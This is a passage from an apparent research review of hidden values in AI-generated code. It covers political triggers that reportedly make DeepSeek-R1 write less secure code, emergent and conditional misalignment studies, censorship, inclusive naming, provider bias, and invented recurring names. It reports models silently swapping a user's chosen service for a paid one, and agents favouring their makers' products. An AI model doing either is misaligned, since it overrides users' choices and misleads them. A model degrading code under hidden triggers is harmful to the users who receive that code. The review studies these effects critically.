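CrowdStrike could also publish what the triggers did to the Western models it tested, for which it gives only baseline rates. It reasons that irrelevant phrases should not affect the code unless the model is biased, but *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) found that they can affect it anyway. The team gave two Western models programming puzzles along with descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. On average, the descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct programs by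 1.54 percentage points, but GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate with every description. Security flaws showed no consistent pattern across the 18 descriptions. A fair control for "based in Tibet" is therefore another place name, such as "based in Portugal", rather than a prompt with no place name.

### A replication that failed

Kroiz and Singh could not reproduce the result, as they reported in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They had to write their own tasks and grading instructions because CrowdStrike had not published enough detail. Much stronger prompts also failed to produce the effect, including one in which R1 worked for a water-treatment company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

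Kroiz and Singh's grader, however, classed 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable with no trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. That leaves little room for an increase. In CrowdStrike's headline result, the odds of vulnerable code rose by a factor of about 1.6, and the same increase would raise 85% only to 90%. Kroiz and Singh acknowledged that their tasks might be too hard or their grading instructions poor, and that they had no background in security. They also tried a separate yes-or-no standard for each task, without success.

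A commenter with experience in web security first suspected the grader, then read R1's answers to prompts without the trigger and concluded that the code was as insecure as the grader had reported. The definition of "vulnerable" may explain much of the gap between the two baselines. A short example that omits standard protections is unsafe to put online, but a lenient judge might accept it as a sketch. No outside team has confirmed CrowdStrike's result for R1, though the failed replication doesn't refute it.

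### What political training did to R1's answers

The evidence that R1 treats political questions differently is much stronger. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) collected 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72, about 11%, R1's reasoning used words from the topic but its final answer used none of them. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics. The gap between reasoning and answer resembles the Falun Gong refusals, although the online service may have contributed to it here.

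*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the behaviour persists when people run R1 on their own machines. The team first had to exclude questions that any model might refuse. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of China-related prompts, largely because the requests were harmful. After removing such prompts, the team assembled 10,030 English ones that only R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these and refused the rest, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases.

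Where people run the model also seems to matter. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems and measured how far each system's answers differed from the others'. R1's answers stood out on DeepSeek's own website, but not on the copy that Amazon hosts. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics.

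This result appears to conflict with *R1dacted*, but the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Naseh and colleagues collected prompts that R1 censors, so their total doesn't show how often R1 censors prompts in general, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum averaged over a general set of questions. The model's weights could also cause some of the censorship, and DeepSeek's website could add more. Hosts can interfere with a model's replies. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept failing at harmless tasks about Hong Kong politics because the provider's service cut off its replies with an "unknown error".

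### Why would politics make code less secure?

None of this explains why political training would affect a payment form. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, R1's training data may have included far more good code for American customers than for Tibetan ones. This would fit the test results, in which the code for American customers was the most secure. But it is hard to see how R1 would have learned a coding style for Islamic State from public software projects.

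CrowdStrike prefers an explanation based on trained values. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. The model would then behave worse in general when those words appear, including by writing worse code in coding tasks.

CrowdStrike suggests that this is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow task worsens a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this effect by training well-behaved models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational.

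For R1, the influence would have to run in the opposite direction, from political answers to code, and stay hidden until a trigger appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides evidence that such hidden effects are possible. It trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good conduct. The model seemed well behaved under ordinary questioning, but it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and these became more common as the share of insecure code rose. However, that trigger closely resembled the insecure code in the training data, while the words "based in Tibet" have no such link to it.

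Refusal training is a simpler possible explanation. A model that has learned to avoid a subject may do a poor job when it only partly avoids it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that R1 can drop its step-by-step reasoning when a prompt touches on a sensitive matter. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models write more secure code on average than non-reasoning models of the same size, so shorter or missing reasoning could be enough to produce more flaws. R1 refused requests for Islamic State and Falun Gong most often, and its code for Islamic State also has the highest published rate of flaws. But R1 did not refuse outright to work for Tibetan or Uyghur customers, so in those cases the effect of refusal training would have to be too weak to cause a refusal.

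Distraction could also be the cause. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that R1 wastes part of its reasoning on whether Falun Gong is relevant to a to-do list, and that it might do the same for the Monty Python film crew. CrowdStrike could check both ideas by comparing the length and content of R1's reasoning across configurations. If the flaws appear mainly where the reasoning is short or keeps returning to the customer's identity, there would be less reason to think that R1 has become hostile to anyone.

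### Do newer models do the same?

The main later test is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor. It used CrowdStrike's prompt pattern on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with eight coding tasks and 27 system-prompt configurations. These included better controls than CrowdStrike's, such as a local restaurant and a personal blog, but the headline comparison was between a neutral user and an American federal agency. The refusal rates below come from a separate set of mock American government tasks on subjects sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* shows which rate belongs to which model.

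| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Only Qwen3-Coder shows a large change, and it runs in the opposite direction from press reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for Americans. Booz Allen's technical appendix gives no margins of error. The team scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, mostly because models refused the rest. That is an average of fewer than eight programs for each of the five models in each of the 27 configurations. The report mentions "noticeably more vulnerable code" on topics such as Taiwanese independence but gives no scores for individual political triggers, so it can't be used to confirm or refute CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

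The refusal results are clearer, because Booz Allen paired tasks about China with matching ones about Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek V4-Pro's average refusal rate of 8%, but the pairing is a good design because it separates reluctance to help the American government from reluctance to work against China.

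One case in the appendix fits the idea that refusal training interferes with the work. Given a military request, MiniMax cited a rule against such work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load six software packages that don't exist, and a scanner found more problems in it than in any other program from MiniMax's politically charged tests. However, this is only one case, and military software may be harder to write.

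Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence did not support its stronger claims and that real government staff were unlikely to write such prompts. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers "pretty implausible" and the difference in security probably small in practice. He also argued that a trigger can come up in ordinary use, since a coding agent may read a licence notice naming the agency that owns the code. Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, recommends banning Chinese models from American government work but concedes that it has no proof the flaws are intentional. Its representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, so the hosts' filters or instructions may have affected the results.

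### What a causal test would look like

Researchers have found part of the mechanism behind the political answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea, and found one in Qwen that tracks alignment with the Chinese government. Qwen produced propaganda when they strengthened this feature, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama.

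A similar government-alignment feature appeared in a small DeepSeek model, but that model is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on R1's answers, so it may have inherited the feature from Qwen. A separate feature in Qwen responded to text about Falun Gong, but changing its strength had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't claim to know whether these features came from deliberate training or from the original training text. They tested the models' answers, not code the models wrote.

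The same technique could test CrowdStrike's explanation. Researchers would give one of these models the 50 coding tasks with and without the political phrases, once normally and once with the government-alignment feature weakened. If the phrases made the code less secure only when the feature was at normal strength, political alignment would be part of the cause. If they still made it less secure with the feature weakened, distraction or something else would be more likely. Researchers would also need to weaken an unrelated feature by the same amount, because interfering with a model's internal activity at all may damage its code.

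Another test is to compare R1 with the retrained versions described in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Other groups trained these on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced the political refusals and left the reasoning ability intact. The effect should be smaller in these versions if refusal training causes it. DeepSeek has also published the base model it built R1 from. If that model already writes worse code for Tibet, the effect came from the pretraining text rather than from post-training.

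The most direct experiment would add political training to a model that lacks it, then test the code it writes. Arbabi and Kerschbaum have done the first step. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on answers to sensitive questions about China, with R1 supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers and Claude the rest. The copies' political answers moved further from those of other models as R1's share increased, sometimes after a single pass through the data. Giving those copies CrowdStrike's coding tasks would show whether the security of their code changes too. Randomly shuffling the trigger labels would then show how often chance produces a gap as large as the one observed.

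## What norms do generated names, schemas and defaults carry?

A test can catch a scoring rule that penalises women or a login page that lets anyone in. But most of a generated file is smaller defaults that would not make any test fail, such as what to call a variable, which language to write a comment in, which columns a table needs and which company's payment service to use.

Programmers have argued in public for years about some of the names used in code, and have left a record of what they changed.

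### The dispute over "master" and "whitelist"

For decades, programmers have called a device or database that controls others the *master* and the ones it controls *slaves*. They have also called a list of permitted users or addresses a *whitelist* and a list of blocked ones a *blacklist*. Critics object that *master* and *slave* turn slavery into a routine metaphor, and that *whitelist* and *blacklist* treat white as good and black as bad and describe the lists less well than *allowlist* and *denylist*. Defenders reply that meaning depends on context and that programmers read these words as purely technical.

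Tayeb and Alahmadi (2026), in *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts*, surveyed 1,212 open-source contributors. On average, respondents reported that potentially non-inclusive terms did little harm to their working lives. Women, non-binary people and US residents were more likely to consider the terms non-inclusive. Over half of the respondents who considered them non-inclusive felt that using them harmed inclusion and team diversity. A model that writes "allowlist" instead of "whitelist" therefore favours one side of a real disagreement, even if many programmers don't feel strongly about it.

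The web framework Drupal replaced the terms "master/slave" in 2014, and the Python language followed in 2018. The main push came in 2020, when Twitter, Apple, Google's Chrome team and others announced similar changes. GitHub, the largest host of public code, renamed the default branch (the main line of development) of new projects from "master" to "main". The Linux Foundation, which oversees many large open-source projects, helped found the Inclusive Naming Initiative, whose word list ranks terms by how urgently programmers should replace them.

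In June 2025 the engineering association IEEE approved IEEE Std 3400-2025, the first international standard on inclusive technical terminology. But in the same year the US standards agency NIST withdrew the inclusive-language guidance it had given its staff in 2021. *From Codebases to LLMs* (Tan, Rahman and Tan, 2026) reports both events and also measures how far the renaming went.

They built a scanner for the Initiative's word list and ran it on 461 Linux Foundation code repositories. To measure the trend, they also scanned year-end snapshots of 169 of the older repositories. Flagged terms fell from 1.18 per 1,000 names in the years up to 2019 to 0.62 from 2022 onwards, a drop of about 47%. Nearly all the fall happened in 2020 and 2021, and the rate has stayed at about 0.60 since. Searching the projects' histories for the first appearance of each surviving term would have shown an apparent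 2.7-fold increase, because that method misses every term since removed.

In 62.7% of all 461 repositories, at least one name in the code still contains a term from the Initiative's most urgent group. Tan and colleagues suggest that code-writing models may be helping to keep the old terms in use, since the decline stopped at about the time such tools spread. They didn't test this, and programmers may simply have run out of easy renamings.

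### What models guess when the old name is hidden

Tan and colleagues tested whether four leading models would put the old terms back. They took 18 functions from the scanned projects, each with a flagged term in its name, hid every occurrence of that term and asked each model for its three best guesses at the missing word. The prompt did not mention inclusive naming. The old term was the first guess in 22% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, and among the three guesses in 61% to 83%.

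Four of the 18 functions were controls whose hidden word was "abort". The word is on the Initiative's list, but it is also the name of a standard C function, so it has no accepted substitute. The models should have recovered it if the test worked, and it was always among their three guesses. The headline rates include these controls, which makes the disputed terms look more persistent than they are, so the table also gives rates for the other 14 functions, calculated from the published percentages.

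| Model | First guess, all 18 | First guess, without "abort" | Top three, all 18 | Top three, without "abort" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 4 of 14 (29%) | 78% | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 5 of 14 (36%) | 78% | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 5 of 14 (36%) | 83% | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 61% | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Without the controls, the models made 56 first guesses, and 15 of these (27%) were the old term. Seven of the 15 came from two functions, which deal with the hardware standards I2C and M-Bus. Tan and colleagues attribute this to such standards leaving no neutral synonym for "slave", but that can't be the whole explanation, because no model put the word first for a function that deals with a third standard, 1-Wire. The sample is also so small that a single function changes a model's rate by seven percentage points.

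The models usually preferred a replacement term where one exists. For example, none of the four models guessed "whitelist" first for `IsHostWhitelisted`, a function in the data store etcd. They tended to suggest "allowlist" or "allow" for functions of this kind.

Either a trained norm or a change in the training corpus could explain why the old term so often came second or third. Post-training could have moved "allowlist" up the ranking without eliminating "whitelist". But code written since 2020 tends to use "allowlist" and older code "whitelist", so a model that only imitates its training data would also give both terms a high probability. The etcd result slightly favours a trained norm, because the models' training data very probably includes etcd's public code with the original name, though it probably also includes newer functions that do the same job under a newer name.

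As with the biased scoring functions, giving the same tasks to a base model and its post-trained version would separate the two explanations.

Assistants can recognise language that the norm discourages. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* (Jacas, Winchester and colleagues, 2025) asked older models to pick out harmful or non-inclusive language from 64 computing terms. Gemini Flash 2.0 flagged 44, while GPT-4 flagged 35 on its first attempt and 24 on its third. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers considered every term on the list harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. A model that recognises a disputed word on request may also still use it by default.

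### Comments

Programmers write comments, which the computer ignores, to explain code to other people. Comments are one of the few places in a program where a model can write ordinary sentences, so its values might be more visible there.

The available evidence concerns the choice of human language rather than opinions. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 on 460 Python and Java tasks. Each task came in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and native speakers corrected the translations. The models mostly chose English names for variables and functions, whatever the language of the prompt. Comments and on-screen text were less predictable, and a single program often mixed English with the user's language. The language of the function's opening line, which gives its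 name and inputs, accounted for some of the variation.

Prompts in other languages did not reliably make the code worse, and Chinese prompts gave the best results on the main Python benchmark. But the people who maintain the program can have trouble with it. For example, an Italian team that writes its requests in Italian may get a file that some of its members can only partly read.

English dominates public code, which is enough to explain why models default to English, even if nobody trained them to prefer it. The default still favours some users over others.

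Afrin and colleagues did not record what the comments said, so we can't tell from their results how often models add moral or political remarks. There are only hints that this happens. The GPT models in the FairCoder study justified extra points for women as promoting gender diversity. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) quotes a project's instructions for its coding assistant to avoid "moral lectures or unsolicited opinions". The project's developers had presumably seen such remarks or expected to, but it's unclear whether in comments or in the assistant's chat.

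Researchers could collect comments that models wrote for ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list or storing job applicants, and count how often they express norms. Comparing them with human comments on similar code would help show whether the models had merely picked up the habit from their training data.

### Schemas

A schema can exclude people in ways a comment can't. If the hiring app's `gender` column allows only two answers, the database will reject any other, and if a surname is required, an applicant with a single name has to invent a surname. Later programs that read the database inherit these restrictions.

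None of the studies discussed so far asked a model to design a database and then counted the gender options, the required fields or the kinds of names the schema accepted. So we can't say how often a model would write the four-option column in the hiring app, or how often it would add a `gender` column at all. The second rate matters more, because a function can score people on sex only if the schema records it.

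A direct test would need to compare the models' code with code written by people. If models usually offered four options and public code mostly offered two, post-training would be a better explanation than imitation. We couldn't learn anything about post-training from the result if public code also offered four. The test would also need to include different kinds of apps, since a clinic has reasons to record sex that a tennis club doesn't.

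### Whose services does the code use?

There is far more evidence about another default, the choice of supplier. Many programs rely on outside services to send email, store files or recognise speech, and requests often don't name a supplier. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) use the term *provider bias* for a model's systematic preference for some suppliers over others. They gave 17,014 prompts, covering 30 kinds of application, to seven models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

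When the models wrote new programs, the team measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

GI = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of providers that appear in the answers, ranked from least to most used, and *x*ᵢ is the number of times the models used provider *i*. The index is 0 if all providers appear equally often and reaches its maximum of (*n* − 1)/*n* if one provider accounts for every use. For example, if one provider appears in 16 of 20 programs and four others appear in one each, the index is 60/100, or 0.6.

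The median across models and applications was 0.80, so the typical result was more concentrated than in this example. Speech recognition had the highest average, 0.91. Over 78% of programs for that task used Google's service, as did 98.6% of those written by DeepSeek-V2.5.

Comparing the generated code with actual market share is more informative than comparing it with an equal split, since some services are better or cheaper than others. Amazon had about 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure 23%, but in the generated code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30% and Azure's only 2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that popularity can't be the only cause of the uneven shares.

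This is suggestive, but market share is a poor measure of what the training text contains. If Azure's customers keep more of their code private, the training text would include less of it than Azure's market share implies. The prompts also used the phrase "open-source services", an odd way to request commercial cloud hosting, and this may have affected the answers. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data and do not settle on a cause.

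They also had the models work on programs in which the user had already chosen a service. The study began with such a case, when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead, while GPT-3.5 only fixed the bug.

Such swaps occurred in only 2.0% of about 571,000 answers, with rates from 1.4% to 3.9% depending on the model. Most came from debugging and from translating Python into Java, though some translation swaps may have been unavoidable because a Python library may have no Java version. When the task was only to add tests or features, the rate was 0.3%. Even a rare swap can do damage if nobody notices it, and in a test with human participants, 87% did not immediately notice the change and accepted the code.

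### What coding agents install

The models in that study only returned text. A *coding agent* is a program that lets a model edit files, install software and run commands, so its choice of tool can go straight into a working project. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code with 100 questions that named no tool, such as "how do i deploy this?" It used four starter projects and three models, and ran each combination three times. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear choice.

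Claude Code picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 93.8% of cases, Stripe for payments in 91.4% and the component library shadcn/ui for page elements in 90.1%. It mentioned Redux, a well-known tool for managing an app's state, 23 times but never made it the first choice. Its choices usually stayed the same when a question was reworded but often changed with the project. For example, it chose Vercel to host every JavaScript web project and Railway to host 82% of Python ones.

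Ong and Vikati have a commercial interest in such findings. They publish through Amplifying, which advertises a service that measures when coding agents choose a client's product and recommends improvements (Amplifying, 2026). The company benefits if software makers believe that agents control access to customers, so its claim that Claude Code is a "new gatekeeper" deserves more caution than its counts of Claude Code's choices. The counts have limits too, because Claude Code extracted the choices from its own responses, and some choices followed from the project, such as continuing to use FastAPI in an app already built with it.

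No one has shown that Anthropic trained Claude to prefer Stripe or GitHub Actions. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether the model favours a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training text. A preference of over 90% appeared in the code without any known training in values, so a strong, consistent preference is weak evidence of a trained value. If a model used "allowlist" or a four-option gender column 94% of the time, the percentage alone would not show that post-training was responsible.

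Post-training may still influence technical choices that have nothing to do with ethics. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the questions with newer models and found that they more often wrote their own code instead of using an existing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 11% of choices, Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.5% and Claude Fable 5 in 21.4%. For caching (keeping temporary copies of data for speed), the share rose from zero for Sonnet 4.5 to 57% for Fable 5. The usual caching tool, Redis, dates from 2009, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the newer models' choices.

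One possible cause is that developers reward agents for code that runs and passes tests. An agent can't finish a task that depends on a service if a person must first open an account, so training might teach it to avoid such services. In one response, Fable 5 gave this reason for not using the database service Supabase. No one has tested this explanation, and Claude Code may also have changed between the two rounds of data collection in February and June.

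### The same question in two languages

A third survey, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), shows how much a preference can depend on the prompt. Three agents answered 60 questions about tools in English and then in Chinese. Two used Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the third was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The questions did not name suppliers or mention China. The table shows the share of choices that went to suppliers serving mainly the Chinese market.

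| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9% | 25.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.8% | 30.5% |

When asked in English, the Chinese models recommended Chinese suppliers almost as rarely as Claude did. The language of the question mattered much more than the model's country of origin. The agents seem to have treated a question in Chinese as a clue to where the app's users would be, and many answers gave separate advice for the Chinese market and the rest of the world.

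The changes often had practical reasons. When working in Chinese, the agents chose Chinese suppliers over half the time for text messages and phone notifications, explaining that Google's notification service does not reach Android phones in China. They never chose Chinese suppliers for search tools. Changing suppliers in this way is a sensible reaction to the prompt, though it could mislead a Chinese-speaking developer whose customers live in Canada.

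Claude Code did not adapt in one category, the choice of which company's language model to build on. It named Anthropic in all 60 answers, 30 in English and 30 in Chinese. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never named their own makers in English, but did so in 57% and 48% of their Chinese answers. Amplifying also reports that Dots, an OpenAI agent, defaults to OpenAI's platform when it builds apps.

Claude Code's answers may reflect loyalty that Anthropic trained into the model, or they may result from its system prompt. An instruction in the prompt could have this effect, and so could merely identifying the assistant as Claude. Ong and Vikati could not separate these explanations because they tested complete products and could not see the system prompts. Asking the model the same questions outside the product would show how much the system prompt contributes.

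### What agents leave out

Omissions are also defaults, and they are common in security. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), Ong and Vikati had Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex each build the same web app six times, three times with each of two frameworks (ready-made bases for an app). The prompts described features such as user accounts and file uploads but left most security choices open. Ong and Vikati then attacked the finished apps in 33 ways. Of these tests, 25 checked stated requirements and eight checked for protection that nobody had requested.

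Claude Code always stored passwords with bcrypt, a widely used add-on package, while Codex always used methods built into the programming language. Both approaches are acceptable. Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens in two of its six apps, and one of these versions lacked two standard safeguards.

None of the 12 apps limited repeated login attempts or sent the standard security headers that protect visitors' browsers, and only three rejected very weak passwords. But all 12 hid which email addresses had accounts and stopped attackers from reaching files outside the permitted folder.

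When a model leaves login limits out of its code, the omission fits another trained norm, doing what the user asked without adding features, so it isn't clear evidence that trained caution disappears when a model writes code. An agent that added ten unrequested protections might be overriding the user, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against. The omission could also come from the training data, where short example programs often leave out such protections.

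The choice of framework mattered more than the choice of agent. Apps built with FastAPI met 92% to 96% of the stated requirements, compared with averages of 73% to 75% for Next.js. About half of the gap came from checks that FastAPI performs automatically. An agent that picks a framework therefore also picks security defaults that other people wrote. Each combination was run only three times, so smaller differences between the agents could easily be due to chance.

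### When developers write down their own norms

Developers don't have to accept a model's defaults. Many projects now include instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md`, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. These files mostly cover practical matters such as how to build and test the program, but some also contain ethical rules.

Treude and colleagues inspected 25 projects and published examples from six. One project told its agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". Another gave much more concrete instructions, listing test names such as John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel and telling the agent to check whether equally qualified people got different results. Instructions like these would be useful in the hiring app.

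In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) looked at 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one matching statement in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects.

| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
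| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Contestability | 1.2% |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% |

The definition is broad, which makes the totals look more impressive than they are. It counts a rule to keep passwords out of shared code as privacy and a rule to ask before deleting files as accountability. Both are ordinary good practice, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may not have had ethics in mind.

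Most of the rules protect the people who work on the software rather than the people it affects. In the closely read sample, 57% of the extracts mentioned developers, maintainers or other contributors, and only 20% mentioned end users or society. The 93 files on fairness dealt mainly with translation and access for disabled people, and none mentioned unfair discrimination. The test names that Treude and colleagues found are therefore probably a rare exception, and for most projects a model's own defaults would determine whether a scoring function uses sex or race.

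Many open-source projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI, but six of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI contained instructions for the agent to remove any sign of its involvement.

Neither study tested whether agents obey the rules. Gao and colleagues describe compliance as untested, and Treude and colleagues propose testing it by running the same agent with and without the instruction file. Most of the rules are requests written in plain prose. Developers can enforce some of them with permission settings or with *hooks*, small scripts that run automatically and can block an action, but only 1.4% of the files with ethical content were technical files of this kind.

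The study of provider bias gives some idea of what to expect, because Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent unrequested swaps by adding a sentence to the prompt. Their small set of tasks included many known to trigger swaps, so the rates are much higher than the usual 2%. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

| Added instruction | Answers that swapped the service |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
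| Answer fairly and objectively | 44% |
| Do not change the service | 20% |
| Use this particular service | 10% |

Swaps increased after the general appeal to fairness, while naming the service removed about two-thirds of them. This pattern may not hold for instruction files, which are longer than a single prompt, or for newer agents, which may follow rules more closely than these models did. If it does hold, a list of names to test will change an agent's code more than a request to follow all guidelines for ethical AI.

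## Who appears in generated sample data and synthetic populations?

Few projects give a coding agent a list of names for testing, so the model usually has to invent people. In the hiring app, it invents the three applicants on the opening screen and the 500 in the test dataset. They are only placeholders, but someone may test the scoring function on them or mistake them for a realistic sample of applicants.

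The closest evidence comes from studies that asked models for fictional experts, story characters and survey respondents, rather than for rows in a database.

### The same few names

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to invent scientists and other experts. Each model version received 30 prompts for a single person, and many also received 30 for a pair, such as two researchers who share a Nobel Prize. No prompt suggested a name, but the same names kept appearing.

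| Model family | Recurring names | Highest rate for the first name listed | Highest rate for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen | 67% | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne, Lena Petrova | 93% | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | no regular partner |

Claude Opus 4 often added a third expert, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. The Gemini row covers only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

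The names also vary by model version. Elena Vasquez appeared in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4's single-person answers but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as active suppression by Anthropic, but they infer it from the falling rates, which an ordinary change in training data could also have caused. With 30 prompts, one answer changes a rate by about three percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little.

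The role also affects which names appear. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test by Jochen Voss in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked 100 separate times to name a software developer, chose Marcus Chen every time. If the hiring app's owner requested sample developers one at a time, all of them might have the same name.

According to Brzozowski and Chung, pairs of names occur together at rates that "far exceed chance". If a model chose the two names independently, the chance of getting both would be

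P(both) = P(Elena Vasquez) × P(Marcus Chen)

If the two names appeared independently, we would expect both in 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the pair prompts. The observed rate was 0.23, or seven answers instead of the expected five or six, which is no real evidence of a link. For Claude Opus 4, the expected rate is 0.10 and the observed rate 0.20. Across all nine Claude versions, we would expect about 13 pairs in 270 answers, and there were 26. These calculations are not the researchers' own, but they support a link between the names, though a weaker one than "far exceed" suggests. Some of the excess may come from the prompts, because both names might be more likely to appear in a present-day laboratory than in a space crew.

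### From placeholder to published author

Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for these names. Some real people are named Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, so the researchers looked for cases where they could find nobody by that name in the stated field and institution. A once-genuine Spanish-language site about volcanoes now presents the two as its expert team. A clinic lists an Elena Vasquez among its staff and uses portraits from a stock-photo site.

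404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* adds two cases. Research Gold, a company that sold entirely AI-generated medical research as human work, named Elena Vasquez as its founder. A false Facebook rumour about a man killed by US Border Patrol agents quoted a nonexistent "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez".

The names also appear in academic archives. Zenodo, an open archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives every upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases can collect. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers. The papers listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but registration records show nearly all received their DOIs in March or April 2026.

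Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The researchers treat this as strong confirmation because they had searched by journal rather than by author. However, they had first found the journal titles in papers by invented authors, so the search was not independent of the names. Liam Chen was second, with 74 papers, and none of the models they tested favours that name.

On ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, one profile lists 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to radiography, with no citations. One paper credits both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne, so its author list combines a name common in one company's model output with a name common in another's. The number of pages combining the recurring surnames rose to 62 in April 2026, while the number for a comparison set of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month.

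The damage to the scholarly record seems limited so far. By May 2026, none of the Zenodo papers had appeared in Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, although two papers credited to Elara Voss had. People chose to upload these papers, with or without automated tools, so the model's default explains the names but not the fraud. The names can help investigators trace text to a model, but Brzozowski told 404 Media that this may not work for long because the names are spreading into other models' training data.

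### How narrow is the choice?

A larger study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), measured the repetition in 44,782 stories written in four languages by 20 models. Versions of a model with and without image input or reasoning were counted separately. Most stories had to include five objects shown in pictures or listed in words. Elara made up 18.0% of the named characters in English, while Jacob, the most popular name in the American birth register for 2008, made up 0.7% of that register.

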